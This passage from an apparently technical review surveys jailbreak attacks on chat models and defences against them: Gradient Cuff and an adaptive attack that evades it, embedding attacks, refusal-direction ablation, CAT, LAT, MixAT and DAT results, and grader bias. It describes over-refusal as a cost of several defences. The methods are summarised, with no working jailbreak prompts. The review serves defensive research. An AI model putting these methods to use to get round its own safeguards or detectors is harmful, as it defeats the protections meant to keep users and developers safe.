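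Successful jailbreaks behaved much like safe prompts. ΔW hardly affected their activations, and stronger attacks produced activations closer to the safe cluster. Their local Lipschitzness rose towards that of safe prompts but did not quite reach it. Appending freely optimised embeddings to an unsafe prompt had the same effect, which grew as the number of embeddings rose from one to ten.

To test whether ΔW was responsible, the researchers scaled it from zero to 1.5 times its original size. As it grew, sensitivity fell on unsafe prompts and rose on safe ones. For the model trained on correct answers alone, scaling ΔW above its original size also improved resistance to jailbreaks while barely worsening results on safe prompts. They saw no such gain with DPO or unlearning.

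Jain and colleagues checked parts of this mechanism on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, using short instructions that paired a word such as "design" with a safe object ("cycle") or an unsafe one ("bomb"). Safe and unsafe instructions formed separate clusters in the chat versions, and the weight changes in Llama-2 were again nearly orthogonal to the original weights. Meta has not released a Llama-2 with instruction training but no safety training, so the comparison is with the pretrained model and mixes the effects of both kinds of training. The researchers measured local Lipschitzness only in the small artificial model.

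If larger models behave the same way, flatness around plain harmful requests is of limited use. The successful jailbreaks ended up in regions where the model was about as sensitive as it is to ordinary requests, and we can infer little about those regions from a small gradient at the original request.

### The refusal landscape around jailbreaks

Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, differentiated another output, the probability that a model's answer is not a refusal. They call it the refusal loss, and it is close to 1 when the model nearly always complies. To estimate it, they sample ten answers and count those without typical refusal phrases. The input they vary is a single vector added to the embedding of every token in the prompt. Sampled text has no usable gradient, so they estimate one from ten random directions uᵢ:

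g = Σᵢ [(f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)) / μ] uᵢ

Here f is the estimated refusal loss and μ, the step size, is 0.02.

Researchers measured the refusal loss of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Llama-2, using 100 harmless requests from real users and 100 harmful instructions, each disguised by six kinds of jailbreak. The loss was steeper around the jailbreaks than around the harmless requests. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) reports that Vicuna's average non-refusal rate is flat and close to 1 around harmless prompts. Around jailbreaks, it peaks at the prompt itself and drops quickly as the embeddings move away. Many jailbreaks are evidently fragile, since a small random shift in the embeddings is enough to bring the refusal back.

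Gradient Cuff uses this fragility to detect attacks. It rejects a prompt if the estimated refusal loss is below 0.5 or if the gradient norm exceeds a threshold. On Vicuna, adding the gradient test raised the refusal rate from 29.6% to 74.3% for jailbreaks and from 0.8% to 3.4% for harmless requests. But jailbreaks need not be fragile. When Hu and colleagues adapted PAIR to evade the detector, refusals on Vicuna fell from 69.4% to 35.6%. They found that such attacks tended to reduce the gradient norm.

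The two studies measured different functions on different prompts, so their results do not necessarily conflict. One found low sensitivity around unsafe prompts, and the other found a steep landscape around malicious ones.

| | Jain and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Output | highest next-token score | probability of a non-refusal |
| Differentiated with respect to | the whole input | one shift shared by all token embeddings |
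| Harmful prompts | plain unsafe prompts, then jailbreaks | jailbreaks |
| Main comparison | before and after safety fine-tuning | jailbreaks and harmless prompts in the same model |
| Models | 3-million-parameter transformer | Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B |

A probability is also flat wherever it is close to 0 or 1. Suppose a model refuses with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is an internal refusal score whose slope is 4 everywhere. The slope of p is then 4p(1 − p). This is 0.004 for a plain harmful request that the model refuses 99.9% of the time and for a harmless request that it refuses 0.1% of the time, but 0.84 for a jailbreak that it refuses 30% of the time. The refusal probability is about 200 times steeper around the jailbreak, although the score is equally sensitive in all three places.

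Sampling noise could exaggerate the difference. With ten answers per estimate and a step of 0.02, each finite difference has a standard deviation of about 11 when the model refuses half the time, even if the true slope is zero. At a refusal rate of 1%, it is about 2. Hu and colleagues prove that the error shrinks with more samples and directions, and their detector works well in practice, but part of the signal may come from noise on prompts that the model refuses only some of the time.

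The studies still disagree about how jailbreaks compare with safe prompts. Jain and colleagues found slightly lower sensitivity for jailbreaks, while Hu and colleagues found steeper slopes. The choice of output could explain this too. The best answer to a safe prompt depends on its content, so the highest score has to change with the input, whereas the refusal probability stays near zero across safe prompts. Measuring both outputs on the same chat model would show whether this explains the difference.

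### Controlling an output through a few activations

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much of the input an attacker must control to dictate the output. Each attack started from a prompt of random tokens and a random target text. Fort differentiated the loss on the target with respect to the embeddings of the first a tokens, and adjusted them until the model's most likely continuation matched the target exactly. The longest target that the attack could force half the time grew in proportion to a:

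t_max = κa

The constant κ was 24 for Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, and 105 for the 2.8-billion-parameter version. For Pythia-1.4B it was 128 in one analysis and 119 in another, so changing the embedding of a single token in that model could dictate over 100 tokens of output. Placing the attack further from the target in the text gave limited protection. In Pythia-70M, κ did not fall until more than about 100 tokens separated the two, and it was still about 8 at 2,000 tokens.

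Fort then converted κ into an "attack resistance", the number of input bits needed to control one bit of output:

χ = dp / (κ log₂ V)

An embedding has d numbers of p bits each, and V is the size of the vocabulary. In Pythia-70M, one embedding has 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits. It can determine 24.2 tokens of about 15.6 bits each, or 378 bits in total, so χ is 8,192 / 378 = 21.7. Across the Pythia models, χ ranged from 15 to 25. It was 49 for Phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model from Microsoft.

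Replacing real tokens was far weaker, since an attacker had to choose about 8 to 12 input tokens to dictate one output token. But a token has only about 15.6 bits, so the attack needed about 8 to 12 input bits per output bit, somewhat fewer than the activation attack. Embedding attacks seem to be powerful because the attacker controls so many values, which supports Fort's hypothesis that networks are vulnerable when the attacker's input has many more dimensions than the output.

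These figures measure how many activations an attacker needs to change. Fort's procedure sets no limit on how far each activation may move, and even a very smooth function changes a lot if its input moves far enough. Fort suggests that adversarial training probably changes χ but does not test this.

Easley and Farquhar's embedding attacks on harmful requests offer some evidence about distance. They limited how many dimensions the attacker could change, for example to 112 of the 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B. Without this limit, the attacks almost always succeeded against every method they tested. The success rates they report after AdLIRA therefore apply to an attacker who can change only part of each embedding but doesn't have to use real tokens.

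The successful unrestricted attacks barely changed the embeddings. The new embeddings' norms relative to the originals, and their cosine similarities with them, were very close to 1. Easley and Farquhar don't give exact values, so these attacks may or may not fall inside a ball as small as CAT's, which would require a cosine similarity of about 0.995. In either case, the defended models remained very sensitive to changes in some directions near harmful prompts.

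### Refusal after latent adversarial training

Abbas and Petrova compared the original Llama-2-7B-chat with versions trained on embedding perturbations and on perturbations at layer 4. For each of 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, they computed the difference in activations, then used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the variation in these differences. They also computed each model's refusal direction at layer 14, much as Yu and colleagues did for ReFAT. They then removed this direction at every layer and token and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused.

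| Version of Llama-2-7B-chat | Variance in first direction | Variance in second direction | Harmful requests still refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| Embedding perturbations | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| Latent perturbations | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

LAT concentrated about three quarters of the variation in two directions, although Abbas and Petrova had expected it to spread refusal across more. They suggest that this concentration makes the refusal direction easier to identify and remove. The direction taken from the LAT model was indeed the most damaging to all three models. The LAT model was more robust to directions taken from the other models.

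The difference between 16.9% and 20.4% is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time. The model trained on embedding perturbations has an advantage far larger than chance would explain, yet its variance is distributed much like the original model's. Concentration of variance is evidently a poor predictor of how well refusal survives ablation. It also doesn't directly measure smoothness, because the variance percentages describe how activations differ between prompts, and a model could respond gently or sharply to movement along the same two directions.

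*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) measures how changing a model's activations affects the negative log-likelihood of its original response, which rises as that response becomes less probable. It finds that small shifts in activations can make safety-trained models produce unsafe answers, and proposes training on perturbations at individual layers as a remedy.

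*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) compares training methods with a similar measure, the negative log-likelihood of a refusal under many steering interventions. Each intervention pushes the activations in a chosen direction. Refusal training without interventions reached the lowest training loss but left the model much more vulnerable. Targeted LAT did better, and training on varied interventions did better still. The study attributes this last improvement to variety, because targeted LAT exposes the model to only one narrow kind of failure in each round.

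This is the closest available comparison of latent sensitivity across training methods, but it does not isolate sensitivity. If a refusal has a negative log-likelihood of 3 under intervention, that value could have started at 2.9 and risen by 0.1, or started at 0.5 and risen by 2.5. Only the rise measures sensitivity, and the starting value reflects the margin.

### Basins in weight space

More is known about how language models respond to changes in their weights. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, then tested their knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. They tracked each benchmark score as the noise grew and computed no derivatives in this experiment. Scores stayed almost constant up to a certain noise level, then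 collapsed. Chen and colleagues call the stable region a basin. Larger models had wider basins, while the scores of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters declined smoothly.

With 99% confidence, more than 90% of random directions left Qwen2.5-7B's score on harmful requests unchanged at a noise level of 0.01. In the worst direction found by gradient search, even the smallest change tested destroyed every ability measured. A model can therefore be stable under random noise and still be extremely sensitive to a change chosen by an attacker.

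Scoring each answer as either right or wrong contributes to the shape of the basins. When Chen and colleagues measured likelihoods instead, the landscape was smooth and continuous. They argue that thresholds alone don't explain the basins, since the model's wording often changed inside a basin while its final answer stayed correct.

Flatness in the weights need not imply flatness in the input, as experiments on image classifiers showed. Chen and colleagues connect the two through the embedding layer, where changing the matrix and changing the input can produce the same vector. For a model with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to its weights, they estimate that the average score after a token substitution is at least

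Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, p is the average score before the substitution and D is the total distance between the old and new embeddings. With the values they use for Qwen, p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, this lower bound falls to 0.5 when D reaches only 0.0038.

They note that a few substitutions, such as a word with and without a leading space, are small enough to matter little, but most are larger. They also describe the argument as heuristic and exclude attacks that greatly change the number of tokens. They widened the basin of a small GPT-2 model by adding noise during pretraining, and the model then forgot less during later training, but this experiment did not measure resistance to jailbreaks.

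### The missing before-and-after comparison

Nobody appears to have published gradient norms or curvatures for the same chat model before and after CAT or LAT. Zhu and colleagues came closest by measuring how far the loss could rise around a text, but their models were BERT-type classifiers. The claim that adversarial training smooths chat models is therefore still inferred from attack results.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the gradients and curvature of image classifiers both at unaltered images and along the path of an attack, and similar measurements could be taken in language models. At the unaltered images, the network trained with a gradient penalty and the adversarially trained network were almost indistinguishable. A short distance along the attack, curvature rose much more in the network trained with the gradient penalty. Measuring only at the unaltered prompt could miss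 the same kind of difference between language models.

A suitable output for a chat model is the log-odds of a refusal y over a harmful answer ŷ:

F(x) = log p(y | x) − log p(ŷ | x)

The comparison could then proceed as follows:

1. Take four versions of one model: the original, one with refusal training on the same data but no perturbations, one with CAT and one with LAT. The second is necessary because Jain and colleagues found that ordinary safety fine-tuning already lowers the gradient on unsafe prompts.
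2. Collect plain harmful requests, jailbreaks that worked on the original model, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and ordinary requests.
3. At each prompt, record F, the norm of its gradient with respect to the embeddings, and how much the gradient changes over a short step.
4. Use PGD from several random starting points to find the largest drop in F within radii from 0.05 to 1.4 average embedding lengths. This runs from the ball that CAT trains on to a typical distance between tokens.
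5. Record how much F drops under token swaps, appended strings and paraphrases.

If CAT works mainly by smoothing, the drops should shrink. For smoothing to explain the protection against text attacks, the drops should also shrink beyond the training radius and under real changes of wording. If CAT works by widening the margin, F should rise on harmful requests while the drops stay about the same. Dividing F by its gradient norm would control for changes of scale. For LAT, the researchers would need gradients with respect to both the perturbed activations and the embeddings, since a model can become less sensitive at one layer by rescaling another.

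F is a single number, so its gradient is easy to compute. Measuring the sensitivity of the whole next-token distribution requires the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. The Jacobian's spectral norm gives the largest rate of change in any direction. *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) points out that the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, requires much less computation. The Frobenius norm is also an upper bound on the spectral norm.

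The fifth step matters because a change of wording can shift a model's output in a consistent direction. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, studied typos and formatting changes in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They found that the average output on altered prompts often differed from the output on the original. Their bound on the total change is

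C + cγ√(2n ln(2m/φ))

where C is the largest average shift, c limits the change to each of n input coordinates, γ is the Lipschitz constant, m is the number of prompts and φ is the permitted probability of failure. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a small Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee robustness when C is large. But if γ refers to straight-line distance, no output can change by more than γc√n, so C cannot exceed that either. A sufficiently small constant therefore does limit the average shift. Their warning applies to models whose constants are too large to give a useful limit, and for those the average shift is worth recording separately.

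The whole comparison would take little compute. With 400 prompts, four radii, five starting points and 20 steps per search, the fourth step takes 160,000 forward and backward passes per model, fewer than the 234,000 that CAT used in training. The weights of models trained with CAT and with LAT are public. The same runs could also compute the singular values of the embedding matrix, which Fu and Wang's theory links to robustness.

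## Tests with attacks unlike those used in training

If adversarial training makes a chat model less sensitive to changes in its input, the protection should extend to attacks not used in training. Two later methods, MixAT and distributional adversarial training (DAT), help to test this. Both keep CAT's embedding perturbations but change the prompts around which the attack searches. Comparing them with CAT and LAT helps to separate the effect of the perturbation ball from the effect of the choice of prompts.

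### Embedding balls around paraphrases

CAT centres its ball on a plain harmful request. *MIXAT* (2025) introduces mixed adversarial training, which often centres the ball on a paraphrase. A language model first rewrites the request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, for example as a question from an ethical hacker who wants to protect a database. For a request x, the permitted inputs are then

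x′ + δ, where x′ is a paraphrase of x and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

By default, half of the training batches use paraphrases and half use plain requests. Every batch gets a ten-step embedding attack with a radius setting of 0.075, which CAT also uses for Zephyr.

The table gives attack success rates on Zephyr-7B for 40 HarmBench requests. The any-attack rate also covers plain requests, AutoDAN, and TAP, which is related to PAIR and searches a tree of rewrites. The last column gives the share of the 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in the XSTest collection that the model answers.

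| Training | Paraphrases | PAIR | GCG | Human-written jailbreaks | Any attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| CAT | 40% | 42.5% | 5% | 5% | 70% | 50.8% |
| Paraphrases, no balls | 2.5% | 15% | 55% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Paraphrases and balls separately | 2.5% | 15% | 10% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 5% | 15% | 74.0% |
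| MixAT with some GCG strings | 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

CAT and paraphrase training are vulnerable to different attacks. Fluent rewrites still succeed against CAT on about 40% of requests, while GCG and human-written jailbreaks succeed more than half the time against the model trained only on paraphrases. MixAT resists both groups of attacks.

The fourth row is a control called DualAT. It trains the model on paraphrases in half of the batches and on balls around plain requests in the other half, but never on balls around paraphrases. Its any-attack rate of 22.5% means nine successes, compared with six for MixAT. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 40% of the time.

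The researchers also varied the share of paraphrases from 10% to 90%. MixAT did better at eight of the nine settings, with an average any-attack rate of 14%, compared with 38% for the control. The exception was 70%, where MixAT's rate was 20% and the control's was 15%. Putting the ball around the paraphrase therefore probably helps. But the control leaves the embedding attack out of some batches, so MixAT also benefits from training on more attacks.

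The extremes of that range isolate the ball's effect better. The any-attack rate was 75% with balls around plain requests only, 77.5% with paraphrases only and no balls, and 12.5% with a ball around every paraphrase. The last two runs draw on the same kind of paraphrases, so the ball accounts for the difference, including a fall in GCG's success rate from 55% to 2.5%. GCG strings lie far outside such a small ball, so its effect again extends well beyond its radius.

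Over-refusal hardly changed between those two runs. The model answered 94.0% of XSTest requests without the balls and 93.6% with them. If the balls had made the model more inclined to refuse in general, it should have refused more harmless requests. Either lower sensitivity or a wider margin confined to harmful requests would explain this result. The comparison also rests on one training run for each version. Three runs of standard MixAT with different random seeds had the same any-attack rate but answered 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4% of XSTest requests.

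MixAT needs attacks computed against the model as it trains. Generating all the attacks in advance against the original model raised the any-attack rate from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama-3-8B. The min-max objective requires up-to-date attacks because the worst perturbation depends on the current weights.

MixAT's advantage over CAT also appears on other models. The any-attack rate was 82.5% for CAT and 25% for MixAT on Llama-3-8B, 92.5% and 15% on Qwen2.5-14B, and 95% and 52.5% on Mistral-7B. But most of the gain on Zephyr comes from attacks that resemble MixAT's training data. The paraphrase attack was used in training, and PAIR and TAP also disguise the request in fluent prose. Against GCG, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks, which were also absent from MixAT's training, MixAT did about as well as CAT. An attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance succeeded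 on 8% of requests to the MixAT version of Llama-3-8B and on none to the CAT version.

### Prompts sampled from a diffusion language model

Adversarial training can fail because the search near a prompt may miss the worst perturbation, or because the training prompts may not cover what people write. Hu and colleagues (a different team from the one that developed Gradient Cuff) argue that earlier methods addressed only the first problem. Their method, DAT, gets its training prompts from a diffusion language model.

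A diffusion language model can fill in missing text at any position, whereas an ordinary language model writes from left to right. The researchers could therefore give the diffusion model a harmful answer and have it fill in prompts that would naturally precede it. They sampled 1,000 prompts for each of 100 requests, tried them on the model they wanted to protect, and kept the 16 per request that produced the most harmful answers. They then ran CAT's embedding attack around each of these 1,600 prompts.

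The tests used 100 requests from a benchmark called JailbreakBench. Best-of-N, one of the attacks, tries 1,000 versions of a request, with scrambled words, random capitals and altered characters. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
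| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT with some GCG strings | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts, no perturbations | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

CAT and the version trained on diffusion prompts without perturbations both have an any-attack rate of 88%, but they are vulnerable to different attacks. CAT searches well around each prompt but covers too few prompts, so natural-sounding rewrites usually work against it and altered spelling never does. Training on diffusion prompts alone covers more prompts but doesn't search around them, so altered spelling usually works and rewrites mostly fail. DAT combines the broader coverage with the search and resists both kinds of attack.

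The perturbations gave no clear benefit against the diffusion prompts themselves. The success rate was 23% without the perturbations and 32% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Best-of-N is the attack in these tests most like the small pixel changes that image researchers study, because it alters the text of a request but leaves it recognisable. Training with embedding perturbations stopped it completely, as one would expect if the training had made the model less sensitive to small changes. But part of the effect must have another cause, because CAT also made the model refuse unaltered requests more reliably. When Hu and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each unaltered request, the original model gave at least one harmful answer for 33% of requests, and the CAT model gave none.

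Training on more varied prompts improved robustness, much as extra images did for classifiers. As the number of diffusion prompts per request rose from 1 to 16, the success rate of the diffusion attack fell from 54% to 22%, while over-refusal stayed about the same. The effectiveness of the prompts also mattered. Training on the 16 least effective prompts per request left the success rate at 61%, higher than the 54% from training on a single effective prompt.

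DAT has an advantage in this comparison because, unlike the other methods, it trains on the same kind of prompt that the diffusion attack uses. DAT and CAT did about equally well against GCG, PAIR and best-of-N, which neither had trained on. Nearly all of DAT's lead in the any-attack rate comes from diffusion prompts.

The same MixAT model had an any-attack rate of 15% in its developers' tests and 77% here. The requests and graders differed, but most of the gap comes from one additional attack. An any-attack rate is only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, because each new kind of attack can raise it.

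The variety of harmful answers that training attacks elicit may also matter. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* points out that a jailbroken model may comply directly, play a role, describe a hypothetical scenario or write code, and LAT's training attacks elicit little of this variety.

#### A bound on the coverage error

Hu and colleagues prove that training on diffusion prompts gives nearly the right objective if the diffusion model imitates real prompts well. Let R be the average worst-case loss over the prompts that naturally lead to harmful answers, and R′ the same average over diffusion prompts. If the loss always lies between −M and M, then

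|R − R′| ≤ 2Mt

where t is the average total variation distance between the two distributions of prompts, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. With M = 1 and t = 0.1, the two averages differ by at most 0.2. With t = 1 the bound is 2, which says nothing, because two numbers between −1 and 1 can't differ by more than that anyway.

Nobody has measured t for real prompts, and it could well be close to 1, since a request can be phrased in many ways and prompts from two sources are seldom phrased alike. The loss in the experiments also has no lower limit, because Hu and colleagues removed CAT's cut-offs. The theorem explains why coverage matters, but it doesn't give a usable guarantee. It also makes no assumption about how far apart prompts are or how quickly the model's output varies between them.

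### Training without a radius

Hu and colleagues set DAT's radius to 10⁷, which is effectively infinite, so the attack is not confined to a small ball and is limited only by its number of steps. They used 20 steps for Llama-3-8B and 40 for DAT on Qwen2.5-14B. They say that dropping the radius limit leaves one fewer setting to tune, and they trained their version of CAT without a radius too.

Limiting the number of steps still limits distance, because T steps of at most η each can move an embedding by at most Tη. But this bound depends on how the attack takes its steps, not on which changes preserve the meaning of a request. Hu and colleagues list a step size of 0.1 but don't report the size of the resulting perturbations, so some may have been larger than the distance between two tokens' embeddings.

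The small radius evidently isn't essential. Without it, CAT cut GCG's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 39% to 4%, while the MMLU score went from 63.8% to 63.7%. Removing the limit would ruin an image classifier, because the attack could turn a cat into a dog and training would still use the label "cat". For a language model, refusal is still correct as long as the request is harmful. The attack is also unlikely to produce harmless requests, because it searches for inputs that make a harmful answer more probable.

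This makes smoothness a less natural explanation for CAT's success. The training objective rewards refusal at any point the attack can reach in 20 steps, and a model can satisfy it with a very wide margin or with gradients that misdirect the attack (gradient masking). Gradient masking can't be the whole explanation, because best-of-N uses no gradients and still failed on every request. A wider margin remains a strong candidate.

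### Over-refusal compared with lost accuracy

Adversarial training lowers these models' scores far more on XSTest than on tests of knowledge. In the MixAT experiments on Zephyr, the share of XSTest requests answered fell by 48 percentage points with CAT, 25 with MixAT and 65 with R2D2. MixAT lowered the MMLU score by only 0.4 points, although its MT-Bench score fell from 61.4 to 54.3 out of 100. In the DAT experiments on Llama-3-8B, the share of XSTest requests answered fell by about 20 points with both CAT and DAT, and by about 22 with LAT.

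The two papers' absolute XSTest figures aren't comparable. *MIXAT* reports that the original Llama-3-8B answered 98.0% of requests, while Hu and colleagues report 66.0%, so only differences within one paper are informative.

In the image experiments, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 16 points. Over-refusal on XSTest looks much worse, partly because XSTest consists entirely of borderline cases, whereas ImageNet mostly contains ordinary photographs. XSTest is closer to a test on the images that a classifier finds hardest to tell apart. Clean accuracy is better compared with refusals of everyday requests, which are probably much rarer. For example, Zephyr after CAT refused about half of the XSTest requests but only 2.5% of 40 simpler harmless questions.

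Smoothness itself would probably cause over-refusal on borderline requests. Suppose a model refuses whenever a score s is positive. It should refuse to explain how to stab a person, with s at least m, and agree to explain how to stab a balloon, with s at most −m. If the two prompts are a distance d apart, the score must change by at least 2m over that distance, so its Lipschitz constant must be at least 2m/d, which is 6 when m = 3 and d = 1. If training halves the constant to 3 and keeps the score at 3 for the harmful request, the score for the balloon can't fall below 0, so the model is at best on the verge of refusing.

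Image classifiers face the same constraint, but two photographs of different animals normally differ by far more than 8/255 per pixel. In text, the right response can change with a single word. One would therefore expect greater smoothness to lower XSTest scores the most, though a general increase in refusals would lower them too.

Developers can adjust the trade-off after training. CAT and MixAT train LoRA adapters, and *MIXAT* reports the effect of multiplying the adapter weights by a factor from 0 to 1.5. Larger factors lowered attack success, but above 1 the models lost much of their usefulness by refusing too many harmless requests. For MixAT, factors between 0.5 and 1 gave good robustness with little loss of usefulness. Hu and colleagues varied the number of attack steps and the strength of the term that preserves ordinary behaviour. With settings that kept compliance close to the original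 model's, DAT was about as robust as the earlier methods.

A model can achieve a low any-attack rate partly by refusing more requests. The MixAT researchers trained two versions of LAT on Zephyr. One answered 93.2% of XSTest requests and had an any-attack rate of 97.5%, while the other answered 38.4% and had a rate of 52.5%. Beyer and colleagues complain that papers on defences seldom report over-refusal alongside robustness, which makes it hard to spot when refusals account for part of a low rate.

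### No agreed attack limit

Image researchers can compare defences because they agree on attack limits such as 8/255, although these limits don't cover everything an attacker might do. Rando and colleagues describe robustness within these limits as necessary but not sufficient, and useful because it allows quantitative comparison. They see no meaningful equivalent for jailbreaks.

Researchers instead rank chat models by their performance against a set of existing attacks, so the ranking depends on which attacks are in the set and how well those attacks work. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note that automated text attacks often fail even on undefended models and do worse than people who write jailbreaks by hand. Tests that use only automated attacks therefore probably overestimate robustness.

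Text attacks are also too weak for a check that image researchers rely on. An attacker with no limit on pixel changes should always succeed, since any image can be turned into any other. If the attack fails, the evaluation is faulty, and gradient masking is a likely reason. A text attack may fail only because its search wasn't good enough.

The check does work when the attacker can set embeddings freely, as circuit breakers show. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models to divert their internal activations when they start to produce harmful content, and reported that unlimited embedding attacks succeeded on 15.7% of requests to their Mistral model and 9.6% to their Llama-3 model. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) re-evaluated both models and raised the success rate to 100%.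 Text attacks also succeeded in tests by Hu and colleagues, at rates of 56% for best-of-N and 92% for diffusion prompts. The model they tested answered 67.2% of XSTest requests, but its training data included XSTest.

An unlimited embedding attack exposes a flawed evaluation, but it can't be used to rank defences that all fail against it. Easley and Farquhar limit how many bits an attacker can use to steer the model, by restricting both how many embedding dimensions the attacker controls and how finely each value can be set. Other teams don't have to use the same budget, so it is not yet a shared standard like the 8/255 limit on pixel changes for image classifiers.

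### Small samples and biased graders

Forty requests are enough to show that MixAT beats CAT, since attacks succeeded on 28 requests against CAT and 6 against MixAT, a difference that can't plausibly be chance. The MixAT paper repeated the comparison on 240 requests, leaving out GCG because it was too slow, and found that at least one attack succeeded on 56.2% of requests against CAT and 6.7% against MixAT. Smaller differences need far larger samples. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 15% and 22.5% would require about 420 requests per model. The paper estimates that running GCG on 240 requests would take six days on one A100 GPU, so 420 would take more than ten.

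Attack success rates also vary from run to run. When the researchers attacked the same CAT model three times with different random seeds, the any-attack rate was 70%, 40% and 55%, and PAIR's success rate ranged from 5% to 42.5%. The widely quoted 70% is the highest of the three. MixAT's any-attack rate stayed between 12.5% and 17.5%, so MixAT still did better than CAT, but the average gap is about 40 points instead of 55.

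Beyer and colleagues compared two popular automated graders on more than five million answers, from 25 models under ten attacks. The graders' estimates of the success rate differed by up to 25 percentage points for particular attacks and 24 for particular models. The graders' biases differed even among four models derived from the same Mistral model. A defence can therefore seem better because a grader misreads the defended model's answers less often.

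Such a bias can change a conclusion. An OpenAI study compared its o1 model with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. Beyer and colleagues estimated from the study's chart that an automated grader rated 274 of o1's responses (88%) and 247 of Claude's (79%) as safe, a significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). When people graded the responses, the rates were 92% and 90%, and the difference was no longer significant (p ≈ 0.38).

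Grading errors accumulate when an attack gets many tries. If a grader wrongly calls one harmless answer in a thousand harmful, an attack with 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of at least one false success. Such errors probably don't explain CAT's and LAT's failures against diffusion prompts. Hu and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each plain request. The grader called none of the CAT model's answers harmful, and it found a harmful answer from the LAT model for only 1% of requests. This suggests that it rarely mistakes a refusal for a harmful answer, though it could still misjudge the unusual answers that diffusion prompts produce.

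#### When an attack aims at the wrong words

GCG and AutoDAN are designed to make the model begin its answer with a fixed phrase, usually "Sure, here". Defences often train models against the same phrase. Beyer and colleagues asked several models for a harmless blog post about a software library and measured the probability they assigned to an answer that began this way. The versions trained with CAT, LAT and circuit breakers assigned it an extremely low probability. They seem to have learned to avoid the phrase itself, even in harmless answers.

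A model that avoids the phrase "Sure, here" will resist GCG even if it would comply in other words. This effect resembles gradient masking. It may partly explain why, after CAT, GCG succeeded on only 5% of requests to Zephyr while PAIR, which relies much less on a fixed phrase, succeeded on 42.5%. GCG results alone are therefore weak evidence that CAT makes a model less sensitive to changes in the text.

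Small details of an attack can also hide a weakness. Llama-2 begins its answers with a white-space token. GCG succeeded on 91% of requests when Beyer and colleagues included that token in its target phrase, and on 63% when they left it out.

### Whether the problem has become harder

Rando and colleagues conclude from such problems that robustness is now harder to define, achieve and evaluate than it was for image classifiers. They point out that even robustness to small pixel changes, a clearly defined problem, remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. Schwinn and colleagues largely agree, and blame much of the difficulty on mixing up whether a model's output is stable under attack with whether its developer chose the right behaviour.

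Both groups recommend narrower problems. Schwinn and colleagues suggest training a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. A successful input is then certain to exist, and anyone can check whether an attack has found one. They also suggest testing whether a model can be made to use slurs, which a simple program can detect. Rando and colleagues mention limiting jailbreaks to prefixes of a fixed length or to bounded changes to a sentence. Such a limit would give text something close to a perturbation ball and make the image results much easier to test.

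One reasonable objection, which Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge, is that narrow tests can miss what matters in practice. Image classifiers that resisted small pixel changes still failed when researchers changed colours or added a patch, and people found the past-tense jailbreak by trial and error, without an optimiser. Another is that preventing jailbreaks may be simpler than classifying images correctly, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions, so even the outputs to avoid are hard to define. Beyer and colleagues add that small, noisy tests can still identify large improvements with few resources, which is consistent with the comparison between CAT and MixAT.

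### Models that accept images

The image threat model applies directly to language models that also accept pictures. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, which the language model processes alongside the token embeddings. An attacker can change pixels almost continuously, so PGD works as it does on a classifier. The resulting vectors need not match any text, so a picture may allow perturbations that a person can't type. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes earlier experiments that used slightly altered images to control safety-trained models. In one comparison of open models under PGD, neither higher image resolution nor a larger language model improved robustness.

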